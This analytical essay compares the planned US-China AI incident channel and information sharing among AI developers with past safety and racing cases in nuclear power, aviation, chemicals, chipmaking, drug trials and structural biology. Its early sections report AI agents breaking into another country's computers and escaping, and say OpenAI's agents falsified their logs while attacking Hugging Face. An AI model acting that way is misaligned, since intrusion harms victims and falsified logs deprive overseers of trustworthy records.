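The new AI dialogue came out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it and held the first session in September. After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments issued statements saying that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes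 the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The leaders also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but the one-page Chinese statement was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. More came out of that meeting in speech than on paper:

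| Subject | Where the commitment appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statements by both governments, September | What the two sides will tell each other |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments, September | What counts as an incident, who answers, what happens next |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks, November 10 | Whether China has agreed to it |
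| AI always under human control | China's account of what Xi told Trump, November 19 | Whether it binds either side to anything |
| People involved in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent in a television interview, November 20 | Which decisions, and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump at a press conference, November 20 | Everything |

The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear promise but has weaker backing, since China has not published the same commitment. The second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November, but no public account of it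 had appeared by early December.

The incident channel is closer to the hotline than to the Incidents at Sea agreement because it gives officials a way to talk but sets no rules for how AI systems should behave. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has announced who will staff the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, because it cannot warn a rival about an escape that a company has kept quiet.

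A warning would also have to be believable. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wondered how either side would show that an intrusion by stray agents was not a deliberate attack. A deliberate attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. In 1967 the Soviets could watch Johnson's planes, but investigators of a computer intrusion depend on logs, and VOA cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents falsified their logs when they attacked Hugging Face. The country responsible could offer more convincing evidence by shutting the agents down at once and giving the victim technical details that help repel them.

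Neither government presents the talks as a way to slow down. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But in the interview about military AI he also said "We must stay ahead", and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists as a new source of friction. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted both to reduce accidents and to extend its lead.

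### How far the comparison reaches companies

Companies can risk experiments with disclosure that armies cannot, but they too have accidents that look like attacks. A known contact and an agreed procedure would have helped when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for the same reasons they helped the two navies. Such a procedure could work even if the companies kept competing as hard as before, as the navies did.

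Slowing the race is harder, and the missile gap is the closest parallel. States could count launchers from orbit. Anyone can now buy satellite photographs of a rival's data center, but data centers are a poor guide to progress. A developer therefore knows less about its competitors' present strength than McNamara knew about Soviet missiles in 1961, and like him, it does not know what they will build next. The missile case suggests that publishing training curves will do little to slow a leader that has to plan years ahead. The leader would also need to know which data centers and training runs its rivals intend to start, the kind of plans that states shared in the Stockholm document's calendars.

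Advance notice could also help AI developers, as the Tübingen researchers expect it to help armies. If developers announced large training runs a few months ahead and evaluators confirmed the dates, no developer could gain much by surprise. But any size threshold for giving notice would invite the tactics used in 2017, with companies planning runs just below it or splitting a large run into several.

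Companies can learn about each other from employees who change jobs freely, a source of information the superpowers lacked. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A company hiding a reckless project would have to worry that any engineer who left might reveal it, whereas the Soviet program lasted for well over a decade before a senior scientist escaped and described it. Confidentiality agreements limit what former staff can reveal, but secrets are still harder to keep when hundreds of people can quit. Staff who move also spread technical methods, which helps companies that are behind catch up.

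Rival developers also share investors, which the superpowers did not. Microsoft has put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would lose on both if a careless race ended in a disaster that turned the public against AI. A common investor could press each company to take more care, but it may want both to grow faster, and antitrust law restricts how far it can pass one company's plans to the other.

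Courts may be the largest difference between AI developers and rival states. A judge can order a company to produce private messages and its executives to testify under oath, as happened in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Soviet officials who lied in their declarations faced nothing comparable. But the founders' emails became public roughly a decade after they were written, too late to calm anyone, and a court will not enforce a promise to slow down if the promise breaks antitrust law. American courts also have little power over developers in China. The comparison with states is closest for those developers, because their governments control much of what they can tell one another.

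## What exchange did between rival companies and scientists

Sharing information can make an industry safer without reducing competition between its companies. Nuclear operators, airlines and chemical companies shared information to prevent accidents, and their records can be used to judge how well that worked. Researchers have also studied whether learning about rivals' work slows a race among chipmakers, drug companies and biologists competing to be first.

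### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had at first made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

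Before the end of the year, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to circulate reports of such incidents and to inspect every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits a plant, watches people work and grades what it sees. The company receives a private report, but at a yearly meeting INPO's president shows the chief executives one another's grades.

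Embarrassment did not always make plants improve. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the plant's management in a letter to the owner's board, and the top executives left. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO has twice given its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

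Owners also had financial reasons to listen. Their joint insurance company required INPO membership and considered a plant's grade when setting premiums. Under federal law, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, and each could now owe more than $150 million per reactor. Rees called the owners hostages of each other because, after Three Mile Island, they expected another meltdown to turn the public against every plant in the country.

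Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO was not the only cause. INPO's reviews could miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

INPO is good evidence that companies can make one another safer, but it provides little evidence about racing. Most of its members were local monopolies in the 1980s, and none could have won another's customers by taking less care.

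### Airlines that pool their data

After two major crashes in 1996, a government commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within ten years. Competing airlines formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team with manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration. The team studied past accidents and agreed on ways to prevent similar ones. By 2008 the risk of death on American commercial flights had fallen by 83%, according to the team, which attributed part of the drop to newer aircraft and regulations.

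Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from routine flights and pilots' reports of their own mistakes. MITRE, a nonprofit, removes identifying details, so an airline can compare itself with the industry average but not with a named rival. Pilots report mistakes partly because the FAA generally does not punish honest mistakes that they disclose. The FAA can also order airlines to fix problems found in the data, and airlines know that a crash at one company can frighten passengers away from the others.

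After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, no American airline had another crash on that scale until January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67. Investigators found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times in just over three years. Officials had enough information to see the danger but had not acted on it.

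Cooperation on safety also did not stop manufacturers from racing. Boeing belonged to the safety team while developing the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. Two of these planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. Team members shared lessons from past accidents, but that exchange gave Boeing no reason to delay its next product.

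### A chemical industry program without penalties

In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes covering pollution, safety and relations with neighbors, and made it compulsory for members.

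The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no performance targets. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and when King and Lenox studied the program, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by how dangerous they were and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster. They blamed the lack of penalties and outside checks, which let companies benefit from the program's reputation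 without doing the work. They added that antitrust law often limits how far an industry can punish its own members, a problem that AI developers would share.

The later study *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that participating in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it.

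But the program seems to have prevented accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Its main estimate is that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction only about a fifth as large. The larger estimate is valid only if pressure from pollution regulators made companies join but did not affect their accidents in any other way, which may not be true.

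One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people, so the company has more reason to use a competitor's advice about explosions. By the same reasoning, AI developers will probably make good use of shared information about thefts of their models, which hurt them directly, but may neglect warnings about dangers that mainly affect the public.

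Responsible Care may also have weakened, for chemical companies, one of the pressures that made nuclear owners take INPO seriously. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, but less after the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. If members suffered less from one another's accidents, they had less reason to press careless companies to improve.

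King concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from outside groups, and often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The Frontier Model Forum, which has not explained how it would catch a member misusing shared information, is more like Responsible Care before that requirement than like INPO.

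### Chipmakers that shared research

In 1987, after losing ground to Japanese competitors, 14 American chipmakers formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. Each contributed 1% of its chip sales, within limits, and the government roughly matched the total with $100 million a year. About 220 of the members' employees worked together at SEMATECH's center in Texas on better ways to make chips.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether members then spent more or less on research. Members might spend more if the consortium committed them to work that also benefited their competitors, or less if it saved them from duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected the whole industry.

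SEMATECH members spent about 1.4 percentage points less of their sales on research than they otherwise would have. In 1991 that meant 10.6% instead of 12%, a saving of about $300 million, or 9% of the research spending of all the companies studied. The evidence is thin, since the sample included only six of the 14 members, and *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. After the consortium began, members' average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales, but non-members' share rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%.

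Irwin and Klenow think members made such a cut by avoiding duplicate research, though it could also mean they were competing less hard. In their model, each member can drop θ dollars of its own research for every dollar the consortium spends. If 14 equal members each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches it, the consortium spends 28 times one member's contribution. Each member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, so its total research spending, including its contribution, falls by 28θ − 1 percentage points. For that fall to be 1.4 points, θ must be about 0.09. A dollar of joint research would replace about nine cents of each member's own research, or about $1.20 across all 14. The members would learn as much as before and could advance just as quickly.

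Members' profits also rose, as Danish concrete producers' profits probably did after the government published their prices. Irwin and Klenow attribute the members' gain broadly to savings on research. But the gain was five to seven percentage points of sales relative to non-members, much more than the savings, so something else must have contributed.

Joint safety research could have a similar effect on AI developers. Suppose two companies each spend $100 million on safety research, and half of each company's work duplicates the other's. If they divide the duplicated half between them, each can get the same results for $75 million. Each could then spend the $25 million it saves on more safety research or on racing faster.

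SEMATECH was itself part of a race. It admitted only American-owned companies and in 1988 turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary. The members exchanged information to compete better against Japan, much as American AI developers now exchange information about attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models.

### News that a rival has failed

Drug companies often learn from public registers what their competitors are testing, and they learn from press releases and financial reports when a rival gives up. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, used this information to study 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014 that had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. He measured whether companies became more likely to drop a project in the six months after a rival's failure.

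| What the failed project had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies quit |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological approach | More than doubled |
| Same approach, different disease | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different approach | No effect on average |

Companies normally abandoned about 1.2% of these projects each quarter, so most continued even when that rate doubled. Across all kinds of failure combined, Krieger found a negligible average effect.

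In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped testing a drug that worked in the same way, and Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. Krieger ran several checks and concluded that his results were not explained by similar drugs failing for the same reason without the companies learning from each other.

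When a competitor's project failed, companies became more likely to continue their own projects only if they had few competitors to begin with. Otherwise they responded mainly to what the failure taught them about the science. The same may be true of AI developers. A company that announced that a costly training method did not work could lead others to drop it. Announcing a success would give others more reason to copy the method, so publishing only successes could speed up a race, whereas publishing failures would slow it.

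News of failures can encourage companies to join a race. Krieger's evidence suggests that drug companies were more willing to pursue risky projects when more competitors were trying the same approach, because they expected to learn from one another's results. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials responded less to rivals' failures. An AI developer that has nearly finished a model may likewise rely on its own tests and ignore a competitor's warning.

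Krieger studied whether companies continued developing their drugs but did not study how carefully they worked. Regulators must review a drug's trials before it can be sold, so a drug company close behind a rival has less opportunity to skip testing than an AI developer in the same position.

### Scientists who feared being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when they did the work and how well their model of the protein fits the experimental data. Researchers can use these records to measure the speed and quality of a team's work.

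Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, compared proteins likely to attract a lot of attention with those likely to attract little. Scientists finished the promising proteins more than two months faster, and the results were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. These proteins might also be harder to study, so Hill and Stein made the same comparison among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. The difference between the two sets of scientists suggests that competition shortened the work by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

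In an experiment with 309 structural biologists, half imagined that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and the others imagined that almost certainly nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They also scored 3.4% lower on planned quality checks and were 5–10% less inclined to repeat their main experiment or run additional ones. The scientists may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, expecting a rival shortened planned work in every field and reduced checks in nearly all of them.

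This experiment included people who expected no rival, whereas every player in the 2026 race experiment could see the rival's record. It is therefore better evidence that learning of a close competitor makes people hurry, although the scientists were only describing what they would do and had nothing at stake. They also learned only that a rival existed, not whether it would take its time if they took theirs.

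Other scientists later repeated many of the rushed studies and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer can likewise replace a faulty model, but may not be able to undo the damage the model has done.

The scientists also misjudged what they would lose if a rival published first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which teams had independently finished the same work before either published. They then asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project that a rival might publish first.

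| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure, all projects | Actual figure, most comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing if beaten | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 13.5% |

A team's expected loss to a faster rival is roughly the chance of being beaten multiplied by the share of citations lost when beaten. The scientists' estimates imply an expected loss of about 16% of citations, while the same calculation for the most comparable projects gives about 1%. The scientists may have been thinking of a wider range of rivals than Hill and Stein counted, but that would not explain why they overestimated how many citations a beaten team loses.

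This is the best evidence from any of these cases that mistaken beliefs contribute to racing. But the scientists were mistaken about how likely they were to lose and how much losing would hurt them, not about their rivals' intentions, so they could have corrected the mistake by studying past races without speaking to their competitors. Hill and Stein hope that their figures will ease the pressure, but they did not test whether scientists who saw the figures would take more time.

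Teams that learned they had lost before finishing their own work slowed down, taking about 1.4 years longer than teams that had already submitted theirs. They used the time to study additional proteins and explain how the proteins worked. They also used a technique that let them build on the winner's results more often. These findings cover only teams that carried on, because teams that gave up do not appear in the archive.

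### How closely these cases resemble AI

| Case | Reward for coming first | Closeness of rivals | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Almost none | Mostly not in competition | Easy: inspectors visit, and emergency shutdowns are on record |
| Airlines | Small | Close | Easy: aircraft record their own flights |
| Chemical companies | Small | Varied widely | Mixed: companies report emissions, but outsiders cannot easily judge how they run their plants |
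| SEMATECH members | Large, but several companies could prosper | Close | Fairly easy: members worked side by side and published their research spending |
| Drug developers | Very large | Often close | Fairly easy: public registers and regulators' reviews |
| Structural biologists | Moderate: winners get 56% of the two papers' citations | Close, but often unaware of each other | Easy after publication, nearly impossible before |
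| Frontier AI developers | Very large, and possibly decisive | Close | Hard: the most advanced models are secret, and companies disagree about what to measure |

The industries with the best safety records had little to gain from being first and could easily check one another's work. Neither is true of AI developers, so copying INPO's inspections or the airlines' data pool would probably help them less. They could still copy some of the pressures behind those arrangements, such as higher insurance premiums after a poor inspection or a law that makes every developer help pay for a disaster.

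Drug development comes closest to AI in the size of the reward, but its regulators prevent much of the carelessness that people fear in AI. Structural biology has no such regulator, and its teams hide unfinished work from one another, much as AI developers hide unreleased models. However, its rewards are far smaller, and a second team can usually still publish. If AI developers believe that the second company to reach a given capability will get nothing, they have more reason to hurry than the biologists did.

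Researchers could test that belief the way Hill and Stein tested the biologists' beliefs. They could ask executives how many customers they would expect to lose by releasing a model two months after a rival, then compare the answers with what happened after past releases. If the executives turned out to be as pessimistic as the biologists, publishing the results could reduce the pressure to hurry without any company revealing its plans. But past releases would not show how much a company would lose by coming second if AI begins to improve itself, since no company has yet been in that position.
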